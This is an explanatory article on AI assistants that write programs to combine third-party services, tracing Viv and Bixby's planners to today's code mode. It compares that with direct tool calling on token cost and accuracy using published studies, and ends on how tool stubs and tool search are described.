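# AI assistants that write and run their own programs to combine third-party services

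## What it means for an assistant to write a program for a single request

Some AI assistants answer a request by writing a short computer program for that request alone, running it at once and reporting the result. The program fetches information from several outside companies and combines it, and may also act for the user, for instance by making a booking. No programmer reads the program before it runs.

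The idea reached a wide public in August 2014, when the journalist Steven Levy profiled a start-up called Viv Labs in the magazine Wired. MacRumors' *Siri Co-Founders Building Viv, a Next-Generation Flexible Virtual Assistant* (2014) repeats a request from his profile: "Give me a flight to Dallas with a seat that Shaq could fit in." Shaq is Shaquille O'Neal, a retired basketball player 216 centimetres tall. According to Levy, Viv's makers had designed the assistant to handle this request by generating a program to link sources such as the flight search site Kayak, the aircraft seating guide SeatGuru and the media guide of the NBA, the American basketball league.

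A flight search such as Kayak is a service, an outside system that other software can use. Its API (application programming interface) defines the requests it accepts and the form of each request and reply. None of the three sources can answer the Dallas question alone. The flight search has no record of who Shaq is, the seating guide lists legroom but no fares, and the media guide lists heights but no aircraft. Someone or something also has to decide how much legroom a man of 216 centimetres needs, because none of the sources provides that. A generated program is useful for steps like this, which connect information from different sources, but it also tends to go wrong there.

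The assistants of the time could not combine services in this way. Their programmers wrote a separate routine for each kind of command, so a question about the weather ran the weather routine. According to Scientific American's *Move Over, Siri The Next Generation of Virtual Assistants Is Almost Here*, Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana could handle weather, sports and about 20 other areas. In KAZU's radio interview *Meet Viv, A More Complex Siri* (2014), the host raised a point from the profile Levy had written, that Siri had been a smaller leap than it seemed.

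Adding more routines does not help much, because the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of areas or services. Twenty areas make 190 pairs and 6,840 ordered chains of three, and a thousand services make 499,500 pairs. Nearly all of these combinations are useless, but nobody can tell in advance which ones a user will want. For example, no product manager would have paid an engineer to write a routine that combines information about flights, seats and basketball players.

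### How Viv and Bixby built the program

Three of Siri's creators, Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Chris Brigham, founded Viv Labs after leaving Apple. They planned to let outside developers supply the parts and have software assemble them. At a 2016 demonstration, Kittlaus said that developers would describe and model what they wanted, "and the computer does the rest," as quoted in Entrepreneur.

The parts were concepts and actions. A concept is a declared type of thing, such as an airport, a date or a restaurant. An action is one unit of work with declared inputs and a declared output, implemented by code that calls a service. Developers also declared how concepts relate. If a restaurant is declared as a kind of business, any action that needs a business can use a restaurant. If a business is declared to have a phone number, an action that needs a phone number can get it from the business.

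The language-understanding part of the system had to turn the user's spoken sentence into a goal and a set of known values. Coyote Tracks describes this step for Bixby, the Samsung assistant that later took over Viv's technology. The developer enters a sample sentence, "what will the weather be like in Sacramento on Tuesday?", marks "Sacramento" as a location and "Tuesday" as a date, and names GetWeatherReport as the goal. The system learns from enough samples to do the same with new sentences.

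The planner took over from there. Viv's patent application *Dynamically Evolving Cognitive Architecture System Planning* claims a system that forms an intent from what the user says and then creates a plan. In the plan, one action turns a concept from the request into a second concept, and another action turns that second concept into a third, which belongs to the goal. Viv's designers liked the example of a user who wants a wine to go with chicken parmesan. Suppose that no service recommends wine by the name of a dish, but that three developers, who need never have met, have declared these actions:

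- menu item → list of ingredients
- list of ingredients → category of food
- category of food → wine

Each step's output matches the next step's input, so the planner can get from "chicken parmesan" to a particular red wine even though nobody wrote a routine for that question.

Real plans could branch and rejoin but could not loop, so every step made progress towards the goal. A valid plan had to connect every value in the request to the goal. In a large catalogue many plans pass that test, and their number can grow exponentially, so the planner ranked them by a separate measure, such as fewest steps or least time or money. Where a value was missing, the planner left a gap in the plan and the assistant asked the user to fill it. "Find Southwest flight status" contains an airline but no flight number, so the assistant would ask which flight. If "Japan" could be a country or a town, the system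 tried both branches and asked the user only when both returned results.

Matching types guarantees that no action receives a kind of thing it cannot use, but it does not guarantee that the chain of actions does what the user meant. Suppose a catalogue has one action that looks up a player's team, another that looks up a team's home city, and a third that finds flights from a city. The assistant could then connect Shaq to a flight to Dallas from his old team's home city, and every type would match. This plan may even be shorter than the one that uses his height. Developers could guard against such accidents by declaring narrower concepts, but that was more work for them.

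Darrow (2016) reported in *The Makers of Siri Just Previewed 'Viv' and It's Scary Smart* that Viv made its public debut on 9 May 2016 at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in New York. Kittlaus asked it whether the temperature around the Golden Gate Bridge would be above 70 degrees after five in the afternoon the day after tomorrow. According to Android Authority, Viv replied that it would not be that warm after five on Wednesday. Answering even a short question like this takes many small operations: turning the bridge into a position on the map and "the day after tomorrow" into a date, fetching a forecast, selecting the right hours and comparing the temperatures.

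The most widely repeated figures came from the same stage. Inverse reported that Viv had broken down one complex question with a 44-step program, and quoted Kittlaus as saying, "This is a dynamic program that in 10 milliseconds writes itself." Entrepreneur printed the same two numbers, but it was covering the same event, so both figures rest on the company's own claim. By Kittlaus's account, the program covers everything that happens after the intent is identified, so the 10 milliseconds don't include the time taken to understand the sentence. They also can't include much waiting on outside services, since a single request over the internet often takes longer than that. But 10 milliseconds is a believable time for searching a catalogue of typed parts in memory.

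Kittlaus had planned a release for late 2016, but on 6 October Samsung (2016) announced that it had agreed to buy his company, Viv. Roger Kibbe, whose job was to promote Bixby to developers, told Morelan in 2020, in *Season 1, Episode 4* of the Samsung Developers Podcast, that the Bixby then on Samsung phones was based on the Viv purchase. Samsung gave outside developers tools for declaring concepts, actions and the type of each action, which marked the ones that change something in the world. SlashGear's *Samsung opens Bixby to developers in scalable AI platform play* describes the selling point as "dynamic program generation", a way to build apps without thinking of every possibility first.

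Users probably got little of this. Kibbe's favourite examples in the interview were a restaurant search through Yelp and a daily quiz question, each of which needs only one service. He also conceded that developers of voice applications still had to be "pretty deterministic" about what a user might say and what should follow. When Samsung released a redesigned Bixby in 2026, Jisun Park, who heads its language AI team, described the old one as a system that sorted the user's words into classes and ran preset scenarios (Samsung, 2026). That is close to what Viv had set out to abolish. Park was promoting the replacement and had a reason to make the old system look rigid, but his account and the earlier one can both be true, because a planner needs a goal to start from and doesn't get one if the user's sentence resembles none of the samples.

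### Code from a language model

The new Bixby is built around a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it computer code, to continue whatever text it receives. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. A language model can handle sentences that no developer anticipated, which removes the weakness that Kibbe described, and it can also write the program.

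Suppose that the user who wants the Dallas flight lives in San Francisco and means to travel on 20 October, and that the model has three imaginary services at hand. It might write this, in the programming language Python:

```python
height = players.lookup("Shaquille O'Neal").height_cm
roomy = []
for flight in flights.search("SFO", "DFW", "2026-10-20"):
    for seat in seats.available(flight.id):
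        if seat.legroom >= 0.45 * height:
            roomy.append((flight.price, flight.id, seat.number))
print(sorted(roomy)[:3])
```

The program looks up the passenger's height, checks every free seat on every flight, keeps those with enough legroom and prints the three cheapest. The model made up the rule that legroom should be at least 45 per cent of a passenger's height, which is about 97 centimetres for Shaq. The rule may be a poor one, but no developer had to think of it beforehand, and general-purpose code allows any other rule just as easily. Viv's planner could also sort and branch, but it could calculate only with operations that a developer had declared.

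However, nothing guarantees that the pieces fit together. If the seating service gives legroom in inches, a generous seat has a value of 38, the program compares 38 with 97, and every seat on every flight fails. The program finishes and prints an empty list, and the assistant tells the user that no flight to Dallas has a seat for Shaq. If the height is in inches and the legroom in centimetres, every seat passes. Both are silent errors, meaning that the program gives a wrong result without reporting a fault. A misspelt field name would be less harmful because the program would stop with an error message.

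Viv's approach could have prevented this if developers had declared lengths in inches and lengths in centimetres as different concepts. The planner would then have needed a conversion between them, and without one it would have found no plan. If developers had declared both as plain numbers, the planner could not have detected the mismatch either.

Some years before language models could program well, researchers tried an approach between a planner and free code. *Almond* (2017), by Campagna, Ramesh and colleagues at Stanford University, presented an assistant that translated each command into ThingTalk, a small language made for the purpose. ThingTalk programs have essentially one form: when something happens, get some data and do something with it. An example is "When a new photo appears in one account, post it to another." A trained translator chose the parts of each program from a public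 catalogue, and because the language was small and typed, software could reject programs whose parts didn't fit together before they ran. Users can ask only for what this form allows, so a request involving seats within flights, or a rule of thumb about legs, would fit it badly.

*Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (2020), by Andreas, Bufe and colleagues at Semantic Machines, a company that Microsoft had bought, addressed a different problem, which is that people rarely put a whole request into one sentence. It was released with SMCalFlow, a collection of more than 40,000 dialogues about calendars, weather, places and people. The system translated each thing a user said into a short program, which it added to a graph of all the computations in the conversation so far. The programs had operations for referring to an earlier part of the graph and for revising it. If the user asked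 for a meeting on Wednesday and then said "make it Thursday", the system changed the day and recomputed whatever depended on it. These programs were more expressive than ThingTalk, but they could still use only functions that the designers had supplied.

### Calling tools directly or from code

When language models arrived in assistants, most developers gave the model a list of tools instead of having it write programs. A tool is one operation of a service, such as "search for flights", with a name, a description and a list of inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a small structured record with the tool's name and input values. Ordinary software around the model reads the record, makes the call and places the reply in the context window. The model then processes the reply and selects the next step. This is direct tool calling, which also includes calling a batch of tools at once and then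 processing all the replies.

For the Dallas request, direct tool calling requires one call for the height, one for the flights and one for the seats on each flight. With 40 flights, that makes 42 calls. If each list of seats takes up 2,000 tokens, the model has to read 80,000 tokens to compare the numbers, whereas a program would calculate the result.

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced CodeAct, in which the model writes its actions as Python instead of structured records. An interpreter ran the code and returned its output or error message to the model, which could then write more code. The team reported higher success rates than with the older formats. Part of the appeal is that models were trained on far more Python than tool records in private formats, and that Python already has loops, conditions and variables for carrying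 one result into the next step.

Code mode, also called programmatic tool calling, applies this to connected services. The model writes a program that calls the tools, and it reads only what the program returns. In the example, the program returns three lines with a price, a flight and a seat number, and the 80,000 tokens of seating data never enter the context window. But if a field in the seating service's reply was labelled as inches, the model would receive only an empty list in code mode, whereas with direct tool calling it would have the reply in its context and might notice the label.

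Viv had to persuade each developer to describe a service in Viv's own terms. Today's models can use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in November 2024. A company that wants models to use its service runs a program called an MCP server, which lists the available tools and passes calls on to the service. Any assistant that follows the protocol can connect to it. MCP standardises how tools are listed and called, but leaves each company to define what its data means. An airport was meant to be the same concept for everyone in Viv's catalogue, but one MCP server might identify an airport by a three-letter code and another by the name of a city, so the generated program has to convert between them.

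In code mode the model usually sees each tool as a stub, a short typed function declaration that stands for the tool and tells the model how to call it from code. For the flight search it might read:

```python
def search(origin: str, destination: str, date: str) -> list[Flight]
```

The model needs only this line and perhaps a sentence of description. When the program calls the function, code behind the stub sends the real request to the service.

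The generated program runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and resources it can reach. The sandbox is needed because a program in a general-purpose language can attempt anything the language permits, including deleting files or sending data to a stranger, and no person has read it. Direct tool calling has less need of a sandbox because the model can only supply inputs to functions that a developer has defined.

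By late 2026 developers could get code mode ready-made from several suppliers. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, brought the name into use in September 2025 with a feature of its toolkit for building assistants. Anthropic followed in November 2025 with programmatic tool calling in the interface through which other companies use Claude. Hugging Face's open-source library smolagents builds assistants that act by writing Python, much as CodeAct did. These are all products for developers, and someone talking to a finished assistant may be unable to tell which design it uses. Direct tool calling is probably still more common. It is the default in Anthropic's interface, where a developer has to mark a tool before a program may call it. The new Bixby also seems to use direct tool calling. Samsung's engineers turned its functions into what Park calls callable agents, which the language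 model invokes as needed. Park says the model generates its own execution plans, but he does not describe it as writing code.

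## When to write a program and when to call services one at a time

A developer can usually let a model call the same tools from a program or one at a time, so somebody has to decide which requests justify a program. Cost is the easiest factor to compare, because it depends mostly on how often the model has to process the same text.

### What the model has to read

A language model retains nothing from one run to the next. With direct tool calling it runs once for each call in a sequence and once more to write the answer. Each time, the software around it sends everything again: the descriptions of all the tools, the user's request and every reply so far. If the descriptions take up D tokens and the job needs k calls in sequence that each return r tokens, the model reads this many tokens in total:

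```
(k + 1) × D  +  r × k × (k + 1) / 2
```

The first term covers the descriptions, which the model reads on every run. The second covers the replies. The model reads the first reply on k runs, the second on k − 1 runs, and so on. The formula leaves out the user's sentence and the tool requests because they are short.

Suppose a hypothetical job has 15,000 tokens of tool descriptions and makes five calls in sequence that return 2,000 tokens each. The model runs six times and rereads the descriptions and all earlier results each time, for a total of 6 × 15,000 + 15 × 2,000 = 120,000 tokens. The assumed 15,000 is modest, since Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives about 55,000 tokens for the 58 tools of five common workplace servers.

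In code mode the model runs twice, once to write the program and once to turn its output into an answer. Suppose the stubs are as long as the descriptions, the program is 500 tokens long and it prints 300. Over both runs the model reads 2 × 15,000 + 800 = 30,800 tokens, and it doesn't read the 10,000 tokens of replies.

That figure holds only if the program works the first time. Each failed attempt requires another run, in which the model reads the stubs, the old program and the error message again. If it took five attempts of the same length, the model would read 102,000 tokens and lose most of the saving. The figure for direct tool calling holds only if each call depends on the one before. If the five calls were independent, the model could request them in one batch, run twice and read 40,000 tokens, which is not much more than in code mode.

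Neither design has to load every description. A developer can supply a search tool instead, so that the model reads only the descriptions it finds. If the search tool takes up 500 tokens and the five useful descriptions 1,500, the same job looks like this:

| Design | Runs of the model | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool calling, everything loaded | 6 | 120,000 |
| Direct tool calling, with search | 7 | 42,500 |
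| Code mode, everything loaded | 2 | 30,800 |
| Code mode, with search | 3 | 5,300 |

Input falls by 96 per cent from the first row to the last, but adding search to direct tool calling already achieves about two thirds of that fall. The best-known figure for code mode combines the same two savings. Anthropic gave the example of an assistant that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer's record in Salesforce, and put the fall at 98.7 per cent, from 150,000 to 2,000 tokens. This figure is a vendor's illustration, not a measurement, and it depends partly on the model loading only the definitions it needs, which is also possible with direct tool calling. Anthropic later reported an average fall of 37 per cent, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens, in its own tests on what it called complex research tasks.

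Prompt caching narrows the gap again. The provider stores its processing of the opening part of a prompt and charges less when a later run begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, tool descriptions come first in the stored text, before the developer's instructions and the conversation. So the text that direct tool calling repeats most often is also the easiest to store. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reading the stored text costs a tenth of the normal price on most models and a twentieth or a fortieth on some of the newest.

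If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the ordinary price and everything is loaded, the invented job costs as much as 40,750 ordinary tokens with direct tool calling and 21,250 in code mode. Code mode then saves the equivalent of 19,500 tokens, down from 89,200 without caching, so a comparison that ignores caching overstates the benefit of code more than fourfold in this case. However, cached tokens still take up space in the context window, so the job still fails if the replies are too long to fit.

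Code mode also saves time. Anthropic estimates that each run of the model takes hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, so a program that makes 20 calls avoids 19 of those waits. But the developer has to run and monitor a sandbox.

### Whether programs get more tasks right

The comparison also depends on accuracy. In *Code Mode*, the article that introduced Cloudflare's feature, Varda and Pai (2025) expected models to do better with code because their training data contains far more code than tool calls, but they gave no test results.

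In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by comparing direct tool calling with writing Python against typed stubs. They gave 309 entries from BFCL v4, an established test of tool use, to 14 models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between November 2024 and July 2026. Each entry consists of a request and some functions, and a model passes if it calls the right functions with the right values. Every model worked through the entries both ways.

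Code matched or beat direct tool calling for 11 of the 14 models. Two versions of GPT-5.6 had the largest gains, at 10.6 points each. But code's average score across all 14 models was lower, at 77.0 per cent compared with 78.6 for direct tool calling, because three OpenAI models repeatedly wrote line breaks incorrectly and lost between 20 and 27 points each. Without those three, code averaged 82.3 per cent and direct tool calling 78.0. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the differences for individual models are small enough to be due to chance.

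The more serious limit is that the stubs contacted no service and only returned the values they received. This matters most in the team's separate test of 52 chains, in which one call needs the result of another. One task asks for the circumference of a circle and then for the perimeter of a square whose side has that length. The program couldn't get the circumference from the first function, so the model wrote the formula into the program and passed the result to the second. A model can't use the same workaround for information it has to look up, such as tomorrow's fares to Dallas.

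Even on these terms the chains gave no clear winner. Code did better for six models, worse for seven and equally well for one. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8 to 96.2 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5 to 73.1. (The text of the paper credits all five Anthropic models with matching or beating direct tool calling in every test, which its own table of chain results contradicts.)

The evidence is better for fan-out, where the program makes many independent calls of the same kind. With direct tool calling, the model has to write out every call, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so reliably up to 70 calls. At 72 it produced the full set only three times in four, and at 100 it never did. When it wrote code instead, it needed only a loop or a list, and it made every call at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 100 direct calls without this problem, so the weakness is specific to particular models,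 but a developer might not discover it until a customer needs to process 80 invoices.

Correct calls are still only part of a finished task. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested whole tasks in an imaginary company with 12 servers and 42 tools for billing, logs, calendars, customer records and the like. A task might follow a chain of records, add up invoices, or change something only if a condition held. A script then inspected the company's simulated records to see whether the work had been done, so a fluent but false answer earned nothing. Rai wrote down the hypotheses and the method of analysis before running the final test, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The test had 119 tasks, and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, attempted them all:

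| Model | Success, direct | Success, code | Tokens per task, direct | Tokens per task, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.857 | 0.992 | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.866 | 0.891 | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.361 | 0.555 | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Gemma's gain in success from using code could easily be chance. The gains for Qwen and Nemotron held up when Rai repeated the analysis with whole templates as the unit. This check was needed because the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and tasks from one template tend to succeed or fail together.

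The score in that analysis combined success with tokens and time, giving 10,000 tokens the same weight as ten percentage points of success. More than three quarters of Nemotron's improvement on the combined score came from using fewer tokens. The success columns are more useful to a builder who cares mainly about correct results. Nemotron's gain in success is still large, but a model that fails 45 per cent of its tasks has little practical use in either design.

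Besides the use of code, Rai's two designs differed in how the model found tools. With direct tool calling, it was given every tool description, while in code mode it searched for tools. The search may explain part of the difference in results, although Qwen still did better with code when a separate model preselected the tools for both designs. Unlike real services, the ones Rai used replied immediately and behaved the same way every time.

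*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared direct tool calling with code mode on real services. The tests used ten working MCP servers, including ones for weather, Wikipedia, Reddit, academic papers and unit conversion. Of the 34 tasks, 20 needed one server, ten needed two and four needed three. Direct tool calling often took dozens of runs of the model, while code mode usually finished after one program. Code mode used fewer tokens and less time on average, with results of about the same quality in most settings. But code mode also had more unusually slow runs, mainly because the model sometimes spent a long time looking for tools.

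The quality scores are less reliable than the token counts. Felendler and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which were old models by 2026. They scored the results with three judges based on GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was used to evaluate its own answers. Such judges can detect an answer that ignores half the request, but they may well miss a wrong number in an answer that reads smoothly.

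*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested two coding agents, which write and repair software: Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The team gave them 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to open-source projects, and ran every task three times in each of three set-ups. The agent had its usual tools in the first set-up, a command line without editing tools in the second, and a single tool that ran code in the third.

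The single tool's pass rate was always within three points of the cheapest alternative's. On the computing tasks, the single tool was 24.6 per cent cheaper with Claude Code and 6.7 per cent cheaper with Codex. On the repairs, it was 19.9 per cent cheaper with Codex but 14.4 per cent more expensive with Claude Code. The 6.7 and 14.4 per cent differences could both be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

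Differences in the length of the tools' replies explain much of the disagreement. Patel's stubs returned only a few words, so a program had no long replies to keep out of the context window, while code mode's longer instructions added tokens. On the chains, code mode used 1.5 times as many input tokens as direct tool calling, and with independent calls it used fewer only from about 26 calls upwards. Rai's tasks included long logs and lists of invoices, and there code mode cut tokens by 70 to 90 per cent. In Rai's preliminary runs, Nemotron failed several log tasks with direct tool calling because the logs didn't fit into its context window.

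Yang and colleagues tested what happens when coding agents lose their tools other than running code. The agents could run code in every set-up, so the study doesn't show the effect of gaining the ability to program, and none of the removed tools was an outside service. The reasons for the cost differences are still useful. For the repairs, Codex ran its model about 18 times per task either way, but its scripts combined several lookups and printed only the relevant part of long outputs. Claude had to write a Python script for each file edit instead of using its editing tool, and it wrote 40 per cent more output. Most of its extra cost came from tasks that it failed. On tasks where all three set-ups succeeded, the difference shrank to about 4 per cent.

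Code mode hurts more than it helps if the model writes poor Python. Even a model that writes good code needs to know what each tool will return. When Rai removed that information from the stubs, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with direct tool calling.

A program suits jobs in which the steps are the same for every case and don't depend on what the data contains. In one of Anthropic's examples, the assistant has to find which members of a 20-person team have overspent their travel budgets. It must fetch 50 to 100 expense items for each person, add them up and compare each total with the limit for that person's grade. A program adds the 1,000 to 2,000 amounts exactly and prints two or three names. With direct tool calling, the model has to read all the items and do the sums itself, and it may skip an item or get a digit wrong.

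Code is much less suitable when the next step depends on what a reply means. Suppose the user asks which complaints on a forum describe the same fault as theirs. A program can select posts that contain a certain word, but deciding whether "a grinding noise when cold" describes the same fault takes judgement, and the answer may suggest a better search. Felendler and colleagues found that direct tool calling suited tasks that involved open-ended filtering, repeated attempts or gradually building up a summary. It sometimes worked better for tasks based on Wikipedia and Reddit, while code worked better for mathematics and unit conversion.

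### The price of committing early

To write a program, the model has to decide what to do with replies it hasn't yet received. Felendler and colleagues saw the effect of this in some tasks that needed three servers, where code mode scored lower than direct tool calling. The failures they examined typically involved a mistake in the overall plan, such as a missing conditional branch. With direct tool calling, the model could often recover from such a mistake because it saw each reply and could try something else.

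In an invented example, a researcher asks an assistant for the next robotics conference in Europe, the usual weather in its host city and recent papers on its main theme. If the submission deadline has passed, the assistant should use the following conference instead. The model writes a program that picks the first conference in the list, looks up the weather, finds the papers and prints the results, but doesn't check the deadline. The researcher receives an accurate report on a conference that no longer accepts papers. With direct tool calling, the deadline would have been in the context window before the model looked up the weather, and the model could have acted on it.

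The model can also repair a program after seeing its output, but only if the output shows that something is wrong. An error message or an empty list might prompt it to try again, but a plausible report probably won't, especially if the program didn't print the deadline.

Felendler and colleagues had only four three-server tasks and describe these failures as outliers. Newer models may also be better at writing out conditions. Rai's tasks included conditional actions and work across several servers, and Qwen completed more than 99 per cent of them in code mode. But every task came from a template, and Rai had checked in advance that a prepared solution could complete it. Qwen's score is good evidence that a recent model can write a branch that the request calls for, but weaker evidence about surprises, such as a conference that has moved online and has no host city, because the need for that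 branch would not be apparent until the reply arrived.

A builder can combine the two designs within one task. The model writes a short program, reads what it prints and then writes the next one. CodeAct worked this way, and Rai's set-up also allowed it, with up to three programs per task. In the conference example, one program would fetch the list and print names, cities and deadlines. The model would choose a conference, and another program would collect the weather and the papers. This takes one more run of the model than a single program, but the pause comes when the model has a decision to make. It helps only if the model can tell beforehand when that will be, though that is easier than foreseeing every possible reply.

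### A rule for builders

A program is a reasonable option when someone who knows the services could write down every step before seeing any replies, including what to do if a reply is empty. It is then worth its overhead if the replies are much longer than the answer, if there are dozens of parallel calls, or if at least three calls depend on one another. Anthropic, a vendor, suggests the same threshold of three as a rule of thumb, but the true figure may be higher when replies are short and caching is on. If someone would need to read a reply before deciding what to do, the assistant should stop there and let the model read it, whether it uses direct calls or a series of short programs. A single lookup with a short reply should always be a direct call.

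The evidence for writing programs is fairly good for bulk data and fan-out. The evidence for calling services one at a time and reading each reply comes mostly from Felendler and colleagues, who tested old models on few tasks. A new trial could test this advice by giving current models real services and tasks in which the replies change the plan. It would use the same tool descriptions and caching in both designs, and check the results against known answers instead of asking another model. Rai estimated that about 300 paired runs per design are needed to detect a difference of two percentage points. If single programs completed as many of those tasks as direct tool calling did, the advice would be overturned, and builders could write programs for almost everything except single lookups.

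## Describing the services so that the model can program against them

In code mode, the model has only a service's description to work from. It can't read the service's code, and it writes the program before seeing any reply, so it has to guess whatever the description leaves out.

### From a tool's record to a stub

An MCP server supplies a structured record for each tool. Part of the record is a schema, a formal list of the inputs that gives the type of each one and marks which are compulsory. The record for an imaginary flight search might look like this:

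```json
{
  "name": "search-flights",
  "description": "Search for flights.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin": { "type": "string" },
      "destination": { "type": "string" },
      "date": { "type": "string" },
      "max_price": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "date"]
  }
}
```

Ordinary software turns this record into a stub without any help from the model. The toolkit described in Cloudflare's *Codemode* has a function that writes stubs in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with declared types. For the flight search it would produce roughly this:

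```typescript
type SearchFlightsInput = {
  origin: string; destination: string; date: string; max_price?: number
}
declare const codemode: {
  search_flights: (input: SearchFlightsInput) => Promise<unknown>;
}
```

The hyphen in the name became an underscore because JavaScript doesn't allow hyphens in names. The question mark makes `max_price` optional, and `Promise` means the result arrives once the service has replied. `unknown` means the stub contains no information about the result. The example stub in Cloudflare's documentation doesn't describe the result either.

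The stub for the Dallas request gave a return type, `list[Flight]`, but few real tools would supply one. MCP lets a server declare the form of a tool's results in an optional field called `outputSchema`. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found this field in only 234 of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers, or about 13 per cent. Nearly all the tools had some description, but 65 per cent of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, in about 15 tokens on average.

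Types also leave a lot open. A `date` of type `string` could be "2026-10-20", "20/10/2026" or "next Tuesday". A fuller stub, this time in Python, might read:

```python
def search_flights(origin: str, destination: str, date: str,
                   max_price: float | None = None) -> dict:
    """Find direct flights with free seats on one day.

    origin, destination: three-letter airport codes, such as "SFO".
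    date: departure date at the origin, as yyyy-mm-dd.
    max_price: US dollars, taxes included. Leave out for no limit.

    Returns {"total": int,
             "flights": [{"id": str, "price": float, "departs": str}]}
    price is in US dollars; departs is local time at the origin.
    flights holds the 50 cheapest matches; total counts all of them.
    An empty list means that no flight matched.
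    """
```

The line about the 50 cheapest matches could change the answer to the Dallas request. If 60 flights match, a program that searches the list for legroom won't check the ten most expensive ones. A model given this line can compare `total` with the length of the list and warn the user that some flights are missing.

### Handling a reply that the model hasn't seen

A model can often call a tool directly without a description of the result, but when it writes a program, it has to name the fields of the reply before the reply exists.

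If the stub ends in `unknown`, the model might write a loop that treats the flight search result as a plain list and prints the price of each flight. If the service actually returns a dictionary with the list inside, Python loops over the dictionary's field names. The program then tries to read a price from a field name such as "total" and stops with an error, which at least lets the model inspect the reply and try again. A more cautious program might use `result.get("results", [])`, which substitutes an empty list if there is no field called "results". This can do more harm, because the program then runs to the end and wrongly reports that there are no flights, without raising an error.

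Rai measured how much this information matters by running the same 119 tasks in code mode with two sets of stubs. One set gave the names and types of the fields in each tool's return value, and whether that value was a list or a dictionary. In the other, every stub ended in `-> dict | list`, which means only that the result is one or the other.

| Model | Success, return values described | Success, not described | Extra tokens per task when not described |
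|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.992 | 0.975 | 1,598 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.891 | 0.664 | 4,372 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.555 | 0.160 | 6,104 |

Gemma lost 22.7 points and Nemotron lost 39.5, both far too much to be due to chance. Qwen's loss of 1.7 points could easily be chance. Qwen may have guessed well, or it may have used one of its three permitted programs to print a reply before writing the real program, which would also explain its extra tokens.

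In Rai's first trial runs, the stubs had no return information, and Nemotron completed 18.5 per cent of tasks in code mode against 41.2 per cent with direct tool calling. Once Rai added the descriptions, code mode came out ahead. The results of any study that used bare stubs may therefore reflect the quality of the stubs more than the ability of the models.

Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and adjusted them on practice tasks, so they were probably better than most companies would supply. The test shows that information about return values matters, but not how much of the gain an ordinary outputSchema would provide. Rai also suggests that software between the model and the services could learn the form of each result from past replies and add it to the stubs, but hasn't tested this. The stubs could then omit a field that appears only when a flight is cancelled, if none of those replies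 included it.

### Finding the right tools in a large catalogue

Even excellent stubs are useless if they don't fit into the context window or the model can't find them. Loading every description is the simplest approach and works for a few dozen tools. Rai tried it with larger catalogues by adding up to 1,958 real tools from a public collection to the 42 that the tasks needed. In the table below, the model was given every description when it called tools directly, but searched for tools in code mode. Each cell covers the same ten tasks with Qwen, so small differences in success aren't meaningful.

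| Tools in the catalogue | Direct, everything loaded | Code mode with search |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 9 of 10, 16,076 tokens per task | 10 of 10, 4,112 tokens |
| 200 | 8 of 10, 148,047 tokens | 10 of 10, 7,766 tokens |
| 2,000 | 0 of 10, context window too small | 9 of 10, 11,942 tokens |

Most of the difference at 2,000 tools probably comes from searching, which direct tool calling could also have used. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) reports that search cut the tokens used for tool descriptions by 85 per cent or more in the company's own tests. A search tool can use even fewer tokens if it lets the model choose the level of detail. The model might ask for names only, then request the full schemas of four likely tools.

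Anthropic has also described a design in which the model browses stubs as files. Software creates a folder for each connected server and a file for each tool. For example, `servers/google-drive/getDocument.ts` contains the stub for fetching a document. The model lists the folders, opens the files it needs and writes its program from them. This design requires a sandbox with a file system. It also depends on good file names, because the model uses them to decide which files to open.

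Cloudflare went further with its own API, which has more than 2,500 endpoints, the addresses where other software can send requests. Carey's *Code Mode: give agents an entire API in 1,000 tokens* describes a design with only two tools, search and execute, each of which accepts a short JavaScript program. The search tool runs the program against the API's OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable file in a standard format that lists every endpoint with its inputs and results. The execute tool runs programs that call the endpoints.

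In Carey's example, a user asks for protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. The model first learns from the documentation which features provide this protection. It then sends the search tool a program that picks out the endpoints with "firewall/waf" or "rulesets" in their addresses, and gets back a list of ten. A second search program reads the description of one endpoint's result to find the permitted values of a field that the model will need. The model then uses the execute tool twice, first to list the existing rules and then to fetch their settings. The model can therefore look up the form of a result before it writes the program that handles it, provided that the specification describes that form.

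The two tool descriptions take up about 1,000 tokens, however many endpoints the API has. Cloudflare compares this with 1.17 million tokens for a server that loads one tool per endpoint, which wouldn't fit into the context window of any leading model at the time. The 1,000 tokens don't include the search programs or their results. A search program must also use the service's own terms. If it looks for "rulesets" and the service calls them "policies", it finds nothing, so reading the documentation first is very important.

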